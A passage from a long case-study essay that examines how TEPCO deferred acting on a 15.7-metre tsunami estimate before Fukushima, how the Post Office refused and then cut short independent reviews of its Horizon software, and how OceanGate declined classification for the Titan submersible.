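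| Shore in front of reactors 5 and 6 | 4 m | 10.2 m | 6.2 m |
| Shore in front of reactors 1 to 4 | 4 m | 9.3 m | 5.3 m |
| South end | 10 m | 15.7 m | 5.7 m |

The water would reach reactors 1 to 4 from the south end, where the ground was at the same level as their buildings, about 10 metres above sea level. A wall alone would have to rise about another 10 metres above the ground to keep the water out, because water piles up against a wall.

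### The estimate goes up the hierarchy

TEPCO's top executives had heard about the tsunami estimate before the final figure arrived. On 16 February 2008 the president, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and other directors attended a meeting where a slide showed a provisional height of at least 7.7 metres, with a note that it might rise. Nobody asked about it. The High Court concluded that the executives had neither approved nor rejected anything that day.

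On 10 June the civil engineers took the 15.7-metre figure to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, who had just become a managing director. They spent more than an hour and a half explaining the figure and possible defences. The figure astonished everyone there who had not seen it before. The engineers told Muto that the assessment gave no clear grounds for it, but that there was no scientific basis for ruling it out and TEPCO would have to accept it to pass the regulator's review. Muto asked for more details, including which permits an offshore breakwater would need. He later testified that the discussion had not reached defences. The High Court did not believe him, because the engineers' evidence and a memo written just after the meeting contradicted him.

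In July Muto decided that TEPCO would not yet plan defences based on the new figure. It would first ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to examine the assessment and revise its method. The society was a reasonable choice for a technical question, but it had ties to the industry. When its tsunami committee drew up the 2002 method, 17 of its 29 members, not counting the chairman, had worked for power companies, their affiliates or their contractors. The High Court found no evidence that this had biased the work.

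TEPCO's engineers then explained the plan to other power companies in a short paper. They wrote that TEPCO could not reject the assessment, and that adopting it would require defences that nobody could build quickly. They proposed about three years of research. In the meantime, TEPCO would use the society's existing method for the regulator's review and go ahead with any defences that were possible. Staff at Japan Atomic Power, another operator, asked whether it was all right to put things off like this, but the company eventually agreed to the plan.

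The engineers' paper gives reason to doubt that the study could have achieved much. In 2008 the society's committee asked eight seismologists to divide their confidence between three possibilities. On average they gave 32.5% to tsunami earthquakes happening only where they had happened before, 28.75% to them happening anywhere but more weakly in the south, and 38.75% to them happening anywhere at full strength. TEPCO also ran a calculation based on the 1677 earthquake instead of the larger wave source of 1896, and still got a tsunami of about 13.6 metres. The study would therefore probably have spared TEPCO the work only if experts had settled on the first possibility, though it might still have changed the height and design of the defences.

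### What TEPCO did while it waited

TEPCO surveyed the coast for sand left by the Jogan tsunami of 869. According to a timeline it released in August 2011, it found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. A trial calculation based on the Jogan earthquake gave a tsunami height of less than 10 metres at the plant, but the High Court noted that a full analysis would probably have raised the result by 20 to 30%. TEPCO also planned to raise some seawater pumps at reactors 5 and 6, because new data had increased the old method's estimate of the tsunami height to 6.1 metres. At the time of the accident, the plant had no defences against water rising above its 10-metre ground level.

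Japan Atomic Power took precautions while it studied the hazard. At its Tokai No. 2 plant, where the equivalent calculation gave 12.24 metres, it built a bank from leftover soil and installed watertight doors, shutters and barriers, finishing in September 2009. The work did not fully waterproof the plant, and the High Court did not accept that the company had done the work because it expected a tsunami above the site. Even so, the work shows that an operator could begin taking precautions before the tsunami estimate was settled.

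On 11 February 2009, senior TEPCO executives had another chance to ask about the estimate. The head of the department responsible for the plant's equipment told a meeting that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres could come. Katsumata, now chairman, was there with the president, Masataka Shimizu, and the head of the nuclear division, Ichiro Takekuro. Nobody asked who thought so or why. A note-taker wrote "problem" and "can't release" beside the entry on tsunamis. The High Court took these notes to mean that the figure was not yet settled.

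The regulator's review might have forced a decision, but it was falling behind schedule. In June 2008 TEPCO expected to deliver the final report on Fukushima Daiichi in June 2009. By February 2009 the expected dates for the six reactors ranged from April 2010 to November 2012, and TEPCO was leaving tsunamis out of its interim reports. TEPCO explained the 15.7-metre estimate to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

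Whether it was reasonable to wait depends on how likely the tsunami was to arrive during the study. The following table compares three estimates of that chance over three years. The expected loss is based on 13.3 trillion yen, the damages that a court later calculated for TEPCO, so it relies on information nobody had in 2008.

| Source of the estimate | Chance in a year | Chance in three years | Expected loss over three years |
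|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 assessment: a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima | about 1 in 485 | about 1 in 160 | about 82 billion yen |
| TEPCO subsidiary, 2004: a 10-metre tsunami at reactor 4 | just under 1 in 100,000 | just under 1 in 33,000 | about 0.4 billion yen |
| The same subsidiary, March 2011: a 10-metre tsunami at reactor 4 | just under 1 in 10,000 | just under 1 in 3,300 | about 4 billion yen |

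The top row overstates the danger, because not every such earthquake would flood the plant. The other two estimates depend on how much weight the analysts gave to the 2002 assessment, and the method was still experimental. Still, a precaution that cost one billion yen and reliably prevented the accident would have been worth buying on two of the three estimates, even if it was needed for only three years. TEPCO ordered the last analysis in November 2009 and received it around the end of March 2011, after the tsunami had struck.

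### Why TEPCO chose to wait

Documents from 2008 show that TEPCO's staff were worried about what would follow once the tsunami estimate became official, as well as about the science. The slides for the June meeting included a warning that showing outside experts the current results carried a "risk". They also included a note that TEPCO could not finish building defences before the final report was due, and would therefore have to decide how to present the results.

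The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up its own commission of inquiry, NAIIC, under Kiyoshi Kurokawa. The commission concluded that TEPCO had resisted new safety requirements because they could interrupt plant operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. It also criticised TEPCO's emphasis on cost-cutting and accused it of using alternative studies and lobbying to delay. It called the underlying fault a "distortion of risk management at TEPCO" (quoted in International House of Japan, 2026).

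In its interim report of December 2011, the government's separate investigation committee put more weight on disbelief. It found that Muto and his colleagues had regarded the 15.7 metres as a hypothetical figure and had not thought such a tsunami would come. Both explanations may be right, since people find it easier to doubt a result that would be expensive to accept.

This result could have been very expensive. Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant, Fukushima Daini, supplied about 23% of the electricity used in TEPCO's area. Nuclear fuel cost TEPCO 0.4 to 0.6 yen per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.9 to 11.2 yen for the fuel for its thermal power stations. TEPCO was already without its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which an earthquake had shut in 2007. However, the evidence that these costs decided the July referral is indirect, because NAIIC was describing how TEPCO dealt with safety rules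 over many years, which does not prove what one executive was thinking at one meeting.

### The case for the executives

Nuclear Engineering International reported that, after the accident, TEPCO argued its staff had done the calculation voluntarily, under severe assumptions and without a reasonable model of an earthquake off Fukushima. Calling the work voluntary overstates TEPCO's initiative, given NISA's request in 2002, but the scientific doubts were real.

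Other public bodies had also declined to rely on the assessment. In 2006, over objections from some of its experts, the government's Central Disaster Management Council excluded an earthquake beside the trench off Fukushima from its planning, and Fukushima Prefecture left it out of its tsunami maps. When TEPCO explained its plan to members of the society's committee in October 2008, none objected. One said he did not expect such a tsunami off Fukushima, and another thought using the assessment in the review would be excessive. The society's method had a good reputation abroad, including with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

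In December 2008 the seismologist who supported the assessment told TEPCO that it needed positive evidence to disregard the government's view, and suggested that it look at the defences at another plant, Hamaoka. But neither he nor anyone else told TEPCO to shut down its reactors while it studied the problem. The engineers who had urged Muto to accept the figure later testified that they had felt no urgency.

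This evidence makes the referral defensible, but it does less to explain why TEPCO did so little while the study ran. Its own engineers had proposed in 2008 to go ahead with whatever defences were possible.

### What each court had to decide

Japanese courts have reached different results on these facts, partly because they were answering different questions.

| Case | Main question | Result |
|---|---|---|
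| Criminal trial of Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto | Did they cause deaths and injuries by negligently failing to act on a tsunami they could foresee? | Acquittal in 2019, upheld in 2023 and finally in 2025 |
| Shareholders' suit against TEPCO directors | Did the directors breach their duty of care to the company? | Four directors liable in 2022; none liable in 2025 |
| Evacuees' claims against the state | Would proper regulation have prevented the accident? | The Supreme Court ruled for the state in 2022 |
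| Evacuees' claims against TEPCO | What compensation does the operator owe? | Courts have repeatedly ordered TEPCO to pay |

The criminal charge concerned 44 deaths, mainly of sick and elderly people forced to evacuate, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the last appeal, making the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final. Katsumata had died the previous October. The courts held that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami in the sense that criminal negligence requires, and did not have to decide whether TEPCO had managed its risks well.

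In the shareholders' suit, the Tokyo District Court had ordered Katsumata, Shimizu, Takekuro and Muto in July 2022 to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the court held that a nuclear operator must prevent an accident even if the possibility is remote, and that the 2002 assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability". On that view, the directors should have ordered defences promptly.

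The High Court required much stronger evidence and reversed the ruling. It reasoned that if directors could foresee a tsunami above the 10-metre ground, they would have had a duty to shut the plant down, rather than let the reactors run for years while builders worked on a wall. The evidence therefore had to be good enough to justify a shutdown to everyone affected, including those most concerned about the electricity supply. The court decided that a disputed assessment with a C grade fell short, and that Muto's wish to have it checked was not unreasonable.

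This reasoning puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the plant is unsafe. It also means that the more drastic the remedy, the more evidence a director may wait for before having a legal duty to do anything, even though evidence too weak to justify closing a power station might still justify watertight doors. The High Court rejected that alternative because operators before 2011 relied mainly on keeping water off the site and used watertight doors only as a supplement. It added that directors should face a stricter standard from now on, since earthquake science is unlikely ever to predict such tsunamis precisely.

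Rulings in 2026 have mostly concerned compensation. On 22 January the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine evacuee suits, leaving in place judgments against TEPCO and in favour of the state. The Nippon.com article *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports this decision but no Supreme Court ruling in the shareholders' suit. On 2 September the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of 221 evacuees and again cleared the state, according to 张's *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (2026). On 16 October the Sendai High Court also ordered TEPCO to pay in another case, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). Under Japan's nuclear compensation law an operator is liable even if it was not at fault, so an award against TEPCO does not in itself show that its executives should have acted in 2008.

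### Whether acting on the estimate would have prevented the accident

In 2008, engineers calculated that the sea would stay below the 10-metre ground directly in front of reactors 1 to 4 but would flood their buildings from the south. The 2011 tsunami covered the whole area around the reactor buildings. This difference was central to the Supreme Court of Japan's *原状回復等請求事件* (2022), in which three of the four judges held that a sea wall designed for the estimate would probably not have kept the water out. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers has since acknowledged that its engineers and researchers failed to estimate the scale of the 2011 tsunami, so a finished study might not have produced the right height either.

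Watertight buildings could have been less sensitive to the exact height and direction of the water. The shareholders argued that TEPCO could have sealed the buildings in about two years, and the District Court found it highly probable that prompt orders from the four directors would have prevented the accident. The High Court thought TEPCO would also have built walls and breakwaters, and could not realistically have finished the necessary work by March 2011, even with an order in June 2008.

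If the two-year figure is right, work ordered in the summer of 2008 would have been finished months before the accident, but work ordered after March 2009 would have been too late. The District Court found that a fifth director had neglected his duty from about July 2010, but it did not order him to pay damages, because by then an order to build defences might not have prevented the accident.

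## The Post Office, 2010–2015: an independent review of the Horizon software refused, then cut short

TEPCO's reasons for waiting must partly be inferred. The Post Office, the state-owned company that runs Britain's post office branches, left clearer evidence of its own. In August 2010 one of its managers explained in writing why it should not commission an independent review of Horizon, its accounting software, and warned that a review could halt the company's criminal prosecutions. In 2012 the Post Office hired outside accountants to investigate anyway, and in 2015 it ended their engagement.

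### How a software error could look like theft

Subpostmasters, most of them self-employed, ran most branches under contract. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the software recorded a customer's cash deposit twice, the calculated figure would be too high, and the branch would appear to be short by the amount of the deposit although nobody had taken anything.

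At the end of each monthly trading period, subpostmasters had to make up any shortfall or accept it as a debt to the Post Office. Some declared cash they did not have so that the books would balance and they could open the next day, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. In England and Wales, the Post Office and Royal Mail, its parent company until 2012, investigated and prosecuted these cases themselves, so they never had to convince an outside prosecutor that Horizon's figures were right. Courts there also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 700 branch managers were convicted (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*). Some 236 people went to prison (City AM, *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*).

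### The Ismay report

Rod Ismay was the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, the department that checked branch accounts and sent out corrections. On 2 August 2010 he sent the managing director, Dave Smith, a paper, *Horizon — Response to Challenges Regarding Systems Integrity* (Ismay, 2010). Former subpostmasters were campaigning against Horizon, some MPs had taken up their cases, and Channel 4 had proposed a news item. Ismay called his paper an "objective, internal review" and concluded that the missing money in the disputed cases had been stolen in the branches.

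Ismay had not set out to test that conclusion. In the covering email, preserved in Hobbs and Ismay's *Horizon Integrity* (2010), he told colleagues that the report "continues to support our premise regarding the integrity of Horizon". In May 2023 he told the public inquiry into the scandal that Smith had asked him for the reasons to have confidence in Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report* recounts that Jason Beer, the inquiry's counsel, put it to him that the report was not objective at all. Ismay's department was also responsible for some of the work that the campaigners were questioning.

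Ismay based much of his case on the Post Office's record in court. Of the 230 criminal cases that had gone to court since 2005, 169 had ended in a guilty verdict or plea. He took this as evidence that subpostmasters were guilty and Horizon was sound. But prosecutors had relied on Horizon's data, so the convictions could not independently confirm that the data were correct. Guilty pleas were poor evidence too. In one case Ismay described, the Post Office had first pursued a subpostmaster for theft, then reduced the charge to false accounting, to which he pleaded guilty. The judge had said there were issues with the computer system that he did not feel able to assess.

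Ismay also pointed out that the Post Office had to correct fewer than 0.01% of transactions. But branches handled about 230 million transactions a month, so even a very low error rate could have led to many false accusations. If one in ten million transactions had produced a false shortfall that nobody corrected, there would have been 276 such shortfalls among the 2.76 billion transactions each year. In 2009–10 the Post Office suspended 199 subpostmasters over shortages that its auditors had found. Most errors would have been too small to lead to a suspension, so this comparison does not show that Horizon caused those shortages, but Horizon's accuracy across all transactions could not rule it out.

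The report also described a fault in Horizon. At a few branches, a new transaction could "stick" on the details of the previous one, and some branches found out only when a customer complained about an unpaid bill. The Post Office had blamed a type of barcode scanner for the incidents, which went back to 2005, but Fujitsu had now told it that the cause was software. Ismay wrote that the fault did not appear to have arisen in any of the legal cases and that the transaction logs should settle any dispute. The report still gave reason for doubt, because the Post Office had misunderstood the fault for up to five years.

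In court, the Post Office asked defendants who blamed Horizon to identify the false transactions and explain what was wrong with them. Defendants needed detailed records to do that, and Fujitsu held the fullest set. The Post Office's contract limited how many extracts it could request, and Ismay himself suggested changing it to increase access. Columbia's engineers had been in a similar position when they wanted pictures of the wing.

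### Why the Post Office refused a review in 2010

According to Ismay, staff from IT, legal, accounting, security and the press office had considered an independent review and kept deciding against it. He gave these reasons:

- Critics would still ask "what if", and defence lawyers would ask questions that the review had not covered.
- The findings would go out of date whenever the Post Office upgraded Horizon or one of the systems connected to it.
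- The accountancy firms Ernst & Young and Deloitte had said that any report from them would carry significant caveats and be of limited use in court.

These reasons are not foolish, but each is weaker than it looks. An upgrade could not change what the old software had done, and the prosecutions depended on data from that software. If two large accountancy firms would not vouch for Horizon without caveats, the Post Office had reason to ask what the caveats would be and whether a court should rely on the software despite them.

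Ismay then warned that "any investigation would need to be disclosed in court", and that if people thought the Post Office doubted its own system, "all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed" (halted). He said this would also raise a question for the Court of Appeal about people the Post Office had already prosecuted and sent to prison. He was probably right about disclosure, because English prosecutors must give the defence any material that might undermine their case.

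The managing director, the finance director and the heads of security and criminal law all received Ismay's warning that an independent review would threaten prosecutions. This does not prove that the Post Office refused a review to protect its convictions. Ismay put the warning after the reasons for the decision, and the departments may have made up their minds before anyone raised it. But it is much better evidence of motive than anything investigators found at NASA or TEPCO, because Ismay wrote it at the time, for colleagues, with no accident or inquiry to answer for.

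Ismay apparently believed what he wrote about Horizon. He said the Post Office had considered a review "purely" to give others the confidence it already had. Someone that certain would expect to learn nothing from a review and see mainly its drawbacks. But a favourable review would have let prosecutions resume with better evidence. Ismay did not weigh that benefit against the drawbacks, or ask what the Post Office should do if some of the people it had imprisoned were innocent.

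Ismay's advice stayed in use. An undated internal note, the Post Office's *Challenges as to the Integrity of Horizon*, repeats that the company had considered independent expert reports and decided they "would not stop speculation". In September 2011, Ismay sent his report to Chris Day, the new finance chief, as background reading (Ismay, *Horizon Challenges*, 2011). According to *The Ismay Report*, a page on the journalist Nick Wallis's website Post Office Scandal, the public did not see the report until 2021, during proceedings in the Court of Appeal.

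### The appointment of Second Sight and its first findings

By 2012 a group of MPs led by James Arbuthnot was pressing for an independent investigation. The Post Office had a new chair, Alice Perkins, and a new chief executive, Paula Vennells. On 1 June Ron Warmington of Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, submitted a proposal. Five days later Susan Crichton, the Post Office's most senior lawyer, wrote to Perkins and Vennells that the company had decided to hold an independent review of some closed, and possibly some open, fraud and theft cases. Counsel read from her paper at the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024).

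The Post Office paid for the review, but it agreed the arrangements with Arbuthnot and the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, the campaign group Alan Bates had helped found. The accountants' task became wider than Crichton's paper had suggested. They were to advise on whether Horizon had "any systemic issues and/or concerns", including in training and support, according to a draft of Second Sight's *Interim Report into alleged problems with the Horizon system*.

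Second Sight took 29 cases from MPs. More than 60 subpostmasters contacted the Alliance, which submitted another 18 cases. Second Sight thought this modest response suggested that the vast majority of subpostmasters were at least reasonably happy with Horizon. That was fair to the Post Office, but software that works well for almost everyone can still ruin a few people.

The interim report came out on 8 July 2013. Warmington and his colleague Ian Henderson wrote that they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the software. They described two incidents in which bugs had produced incorrect balances or transactions at 76 branches, and they criticised the Post Office for failing to look for the root causes of the problems subpostmasters reported.

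The Post Office publicly emphasised that investigators had found no system-wide problems. The 76 branches mattered more to a prosecutor, because one bug in one branch could make a conviction unsafe. The reassuring finding nevertheless persisted for years. Richard Callard, who represented the government on the Post Office's board, apparently told his successor that investigators had found no systematic errors, according to Post Office Scandal's *The Second Sight Interim Report*.

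In the days before publication, Vennells was considering how far back the Post Office should look at its own prosecutions. Mark Davies, her communications director, advised her not to promise to examine past cases, because that would put the story on the front pages. She replied that she would take his "steer". The Post Office's outside lawyers then reviewed only prosecutions from 2010 onwards, which left out most of the people it had convicted on Horizon evidence. When the inquiry showed Vennells her emails with Davies in May 2024, she said she did not recall deciding against a review of all past cases.

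### The disputes over documents and scope

In August 2013 the Post Office set up a mediation scheme for subpostmasters, and about 150 applied. The Post Office investigated each complaint, Second Sight reviewed it, and a working group under Sir Anthony Hooper, a retired appeal judge, oversaw the process. As Second Sight's accountants examined individual cases in detail, their relations with the Post Office deteriorated.

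The main dispute concerned documents. Second Sight asked for three sets that it said it never received in full:

- The Post Office's legal files on the people it had prosecuted. In 2012 Henderson had read the file on Jo Hamilton, a subpostmaster who had pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office charged her with theft. Its own investigator had written that he could find no evidence of theft.
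- Emails from 2008 of Post Office staff who worked at Fujitsu's offices in Bracknell. A subpostmaster, Michael Rudkin, claimed that he had seen someone there alter live branch data that year.
- Records of the suspense accounts, where the Post Office held money that it could not match to a transaction. If errors had taken money from branches, some of it might have ended up there.

The Post Office replied that the accountants had enough material without its legal files, and that the files were covered by legal privilege, the right to keep communications with one's lawyers confidential. The Post Office could have waived this right. By relying on it, the company prevented the investigators from checking whether its prosecutors had had evidence of theft. In February 2015 Henderson complained about the withheld files to a House of Commons committee, with Vennells sitting beside him.

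The Post Office and Second Sight also disagreed about scope. Second Sight had begun to comment on the subpostmasters' contract and on how the Post Office investigated and prosecuted people. The Post Office objected that these subjects were outside the scheme and that accountants had no expertise in criminal law. It had some grounds to object, because the remit concerned Horizon, training and support. But the shortfalls Horizon caused did most of their harm through the contract and the courts, which an investigation of the software alone would have missed. Warmington told the inquiry that he had warned Crichton about possible miscarriages of justice as early as 2012, according to Post Office Scandal's *Second Sight tell it straight*.

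On 10 March 2015 the Post Office closed the working group and gave Second Sight notice, though it let the firm finish its reviews of individual cases. The Post Office said it had finished investigating all the complaints, that nobody had found a system-wide fault, and that it would offer mediation to every remaining applicant whose case a court had not already decided. The subpostmasters' supporters thought it was getting rid of investigators who had become too critical. The timing fits that view, since Second Sight was completing a second general report, but the scheme's work was also ending. In that report, dated 9 April, Second Sight wrote that Horizon could in some circumstances be systemically flawed from a user's point of view, and that it could not complete its work without the missing documents. The Post Office published a long rebuttal.

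The surviving evidence about these disputes is uneven. Henderson said in his *Witness Statement* to the inquiry that he was working from 64 of the more than 34,000 documents he had once held.

### The chairman's review

After the Post Office cut the independent review short in 2015, its new chairman, Tim Parker, asked the barrister Jonathan Swift to examine how the company had handled the complaints. In the *Chairmans Review* (2016), Swift and his junior, Christopher Knight, asked what the Post Office had done between 2010 and 2015 and whether it could reasonably do anything more to fill the gaps. They recommended further work, including investigating whether Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without subpostmasters knowing.

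Some of that work began, but Parker stopped it on legal advice in June 2016, after subpostmasters had started a group action in the High Court. He did not share the review with the rest of the board, and told the inquiry that the company's top lawyer had advised him not to because of privilege. Companies facing a lawsuit often route such work through their lawyers, but here it left the other directors defending an expensive case about Horizon without having seen the most recent independent opinion on what the Post Office had failed to check.

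### What the High Court found about the software

On 16 December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser gave judgment on Horizon in *Bates v Post Office*, the group action by 555 claimants. He found that the original version of the software, which the Post Office used until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Horizon Online, which replaced it, was better but still had a significant number of bugs. The version in use from 2017 was far more robust.

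Fraser found that bugs in the first two versions of Horizon could create false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so on many occasions. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert or change transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In 2010 Ismay had based his confidence in the system partly on "the absence of 'backdoors'" and had told colleagues that only branch staff could create or accept transactions. An outside reviewer could have checked that claim by asking Fujitsu's support staff what they could do.

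Fraser did not rule on any individual's guilt. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 subpostmasters, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

### What managers knew and what they arranged not to learn

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chaired the inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. Most of it concerns the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, but he also found that some Post Office employees, senior and junior, knew or at least should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. The company nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", he found. Newspapers summarised the finding about employees' knowledge differently. The Independent's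 *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reported that some senior people were aware of Horizon's faults, while Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reported that they should have known.

Williams has not yet published his conclusions on who knew what, and when. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (July 2026), he wrote that he would publish the other five volumes together and was still "some months away" from finishing. At the end of November the volumes had not appeared, and Rowe reported that police were focusing on 15 suspects and had not yet submitted files for charging decisions.

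Documents already public show that some people at the Post Office knew about particular faults. In the autumn of 2010, within about two months of Ismay's report, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug in Horizon Online that had affected about 60 branches. Their notes record a worry that branches would use the bug to blame Horizon for other shortfalls, and that it might affect court cases. On 8 October a Post Office security manager sent the notes to the company's criminal lawyers. Three days later Seema Misra, a subpostmaster who blamed Horizon for her shortfall, went on trial in Guildford. Her defence never received the notes, and she went to prison while pregnant.

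By July 2013 Vennells and the board had learned from Second Sight's interim report that Horizon had bugs. That month Simon Clarke, a barrister at the Post Office's outside law firm, advised that Gareth Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution, had known about bugs and not told the courts. The Post Office did not give this advice to the people convicted in its prosecutions until 2020. Vennells told the inquiry that she had not seen it at the time. Whoever was responsible, withholding the advice from defendants hid information the Post Office already had, which is different from declining to gather it.

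The Post Office declined to find out how many shortfalls Horizon had caused and how many of the people convicted in the company's prosecutions were innocent. Knowing about a few bugs did not answer either question. In 2010 the company refused a review that might have answered them. In 2013 it left the older prosecutions out of its own check. It also kept its legal files from Second Sight and stopped the work that followed Swift's review. Each decision had a separate explanation at the time, such as publicity, privilege or litigation, and different people made them, so they do not prove a single plan. But they all allowed senior managers to go on saying, perhaps sincerely, that nobody had shown Horizon to be at fault. Sociologists call ignorance that is useful in this way strategic ignorance.

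### Whether a review in 2010 would have changed anything

A review in 2010 would have come too late to prevent most of the convictions, because the Post Office had been prosecuting people on Horizon evidence for about ten years. Ismay counted 12 live criminal cases in which the defence was thought to be challenging Horizon, and a review could still have affected those. If Ismay was right about the consequences, it would also have halted new prosecutions and sent older cases to the Court of Appeal. The first convictions were not overturned until 2020, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026).

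It is less certain that reviewers would have found enough. Second Sight worked for a year before its interim report and found no system-wide fault, and a similar result in 2010 might have strengthened the Post Office's confidence in Horizon. The experts in the High Court case learned a great deal from Fujitsu's records of known errors and support calls, which already existed in 2010. Reviewers with access to those records would have had a good chance of discovering that Horizon could create shortfalls, but they might have missed it if they could test only a few branches.

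The Post Office also weighed the risks to itself rather than to subpostmasters, who stood to lose most from an undetected fault and had no part in the decision. Ismay's warning concerned its prosecutions and reputation. Taxpayers have since paid for much of the damage. By 30 September 2026, the Horizon compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

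## The Titan submersible, 2018–2023: outside inspection refused and warning data not examined

OceanGate, an American company that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, planned to have independent experts check its submersible, Titan, but gave up the plan in 2018. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded about 3,350 metres down in the North Atlantic, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, who was piloting it.

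The US Coast Guard, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) investigated the implosion. Jason Neubauer, who chaired the Coast Guard's inquiry, called the deaths preventable, according to Sea Technology's *USCG Report*. The most detailed evidence about the hull is in the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) and the TSB's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (June 2026).

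Builders of deep-diving submersibles normally use a sphere of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder about 13 centimetres thick with a titanium dome at each end. It had room for five people and was lighter than a metal hull, so it was cheaper to transport and launch. The Canadian investigators knew of no other carbon-fibre hull that had carried people into the deep ocean. The first cylinder OceanGate built cracked in 2019, and the second imploded.

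### Why OceanGate declined classification

Classification is a form of outside inspection carried out by non-governmental organisations called classification societies, which publish rules for building and running ships. A society reviews a vessel's plans, watches the critical tests and surveys the finished vessel. If the vessel meets the rules, the society issues a certificate, and the vessel must pass further surveys to keep it.

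OceanGate was familiar with classification. The American Bureau of Shipping classed another of its submersibles, Antipodes, for as long as the company owned it, and OceanGate had planned to class Titan too, through Lloyd's Register or DNV. Its first director of engineering told investigators that Rush was funding the process himself, decided it would take too long, and was "extremely pressured for funding". Rush told another member of the industry that classification was "too expensive" and "not doable".

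In public, the company gave different reasons for not having Titan classed. OceanGate's 2019 website post *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* acknowledged that classing assures owners, insurers and regulators about a vessel's design and construction. But in a passage quoted by the Washington Examiner, it argued that approving a new design often took several years because no standards existed for it. It also argued that classing alone could not make a dive safe, since surveyors came once a year at best and could not ensure that the operator followed its own procedures.

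Both arguments are partly valid. No recognised standard covered carbon-fibre submersible hulls, so OceanGate and a classification society would have had to work out which tests to run. But DNV and the American Bureau of Shipping had rules for approving alternative materials. The lack of a standard also made testing more valuable, because nobody had experience of how such a hull would wear out. The argument about procedures is a reason to check the crew's work as well as the hull.

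Classification might have delayed Titan less than OceanGate feared, since the submersible first reached the Titanic in July 2021, more than three years after the company abandoned classification. According to the Marine Technology Society, an industry body, nine other crewed submersibles in service could dive below 4,000 metres, and all operated under a classification society or a military standard. However, none carried paying passengers, so their owners did not face quite the same commercial pressure.

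### The requests for checks in 2018 and 2019

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first Titan in January 2018, when the engineers were about to hand it over to his department, and wrote a report on its faults. A protective coating already hid the outside of the cylinder, but he could examine the pieces that workers had trimmed from its ends. These pieces contained voids and places where the layers of carbon fibre had separated (delaminations).

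Lochridge asked for a full inspection of the cylinder and its glued joints, with the results available before anyone dived in it. He also asked for the test results for the viewport. The manufacturer had rated the viewport to about 650 metres, a fraction of the depth of the Titanic, and had told OceanGate that it needed more testing. To save money, OceanGate installed it without first doing the tests. Lochridge also urged the company to have the American Bureau of Shipping inspect and certify Titan, according to Outside.

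Rush discussed the report with Lochridge on 19 January and recorded the conversation. Rush acknowledged that Lochridge had "serious concerns" about Titan's safety "from the very fundamental level". OceanGate dismissed Lochridge four days later. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada attributed the dismissal to his disagreement with Rush about safety.

Lochridge then complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, under a law that protects seamen from retaliation. He told its investigator that the trimmed pieces were "like Swiss cheese". OceanGate sued him, claiming among other things that he had broken a non-disclosure agreement, and he dropped the complaint. OSHA typically wrote to the Coast Guard when it opened or closed such a case, but neither the OSHA investigator nor the Coast Guard officer in charge of inspections could recall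 any contact between the two agencies about this one.

In February 2018 members of the Marine Technology Society's submarine committee met at a conference and decided to write to Rush. Their letter expressed "unanimous concern" and warned that OceanGate's experimental approach could have consequences "from minor to catastrophic". It recommended a programme of prototype tests that a classification society would review and witness. It also accused OceanGate of misleading the public. One signatory complained to Rush that the company's website implied Titan was classed.

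Dozens of people in the industry signed the letter, but the society never formally sent it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the committee's chair told Rush what the letter said, and one signatory told the US investigators that Rush had received a copy. OceanGate later changed its website to call Titan "experimental". The society had no power to make OceanGate do the tests.

In 2019, after people inside Titan had heard cracking sounds on several test dives, an employee noticed a crack in the cylinder. It had started at a delamination beneath the surface, the kind of fault Lochridge had wanted someone to look for. The first director of engineering, who had designed the vessel, told Rush that the hull was "done" and refused to sign off on that summer's Titanic expedition. OceanGate dismissed him soon afterwards.

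But OceanGate also cancelled the expedition and sent the hull to a pressure-testing facility in Maryland, where tests revealed more cracks. The company then stopped using the hull. OceanGate could therefore act on evidence of damage, at least when the damage was visible and the experts who examined it agreed.

### The tests OceanGate skipped on the second hull

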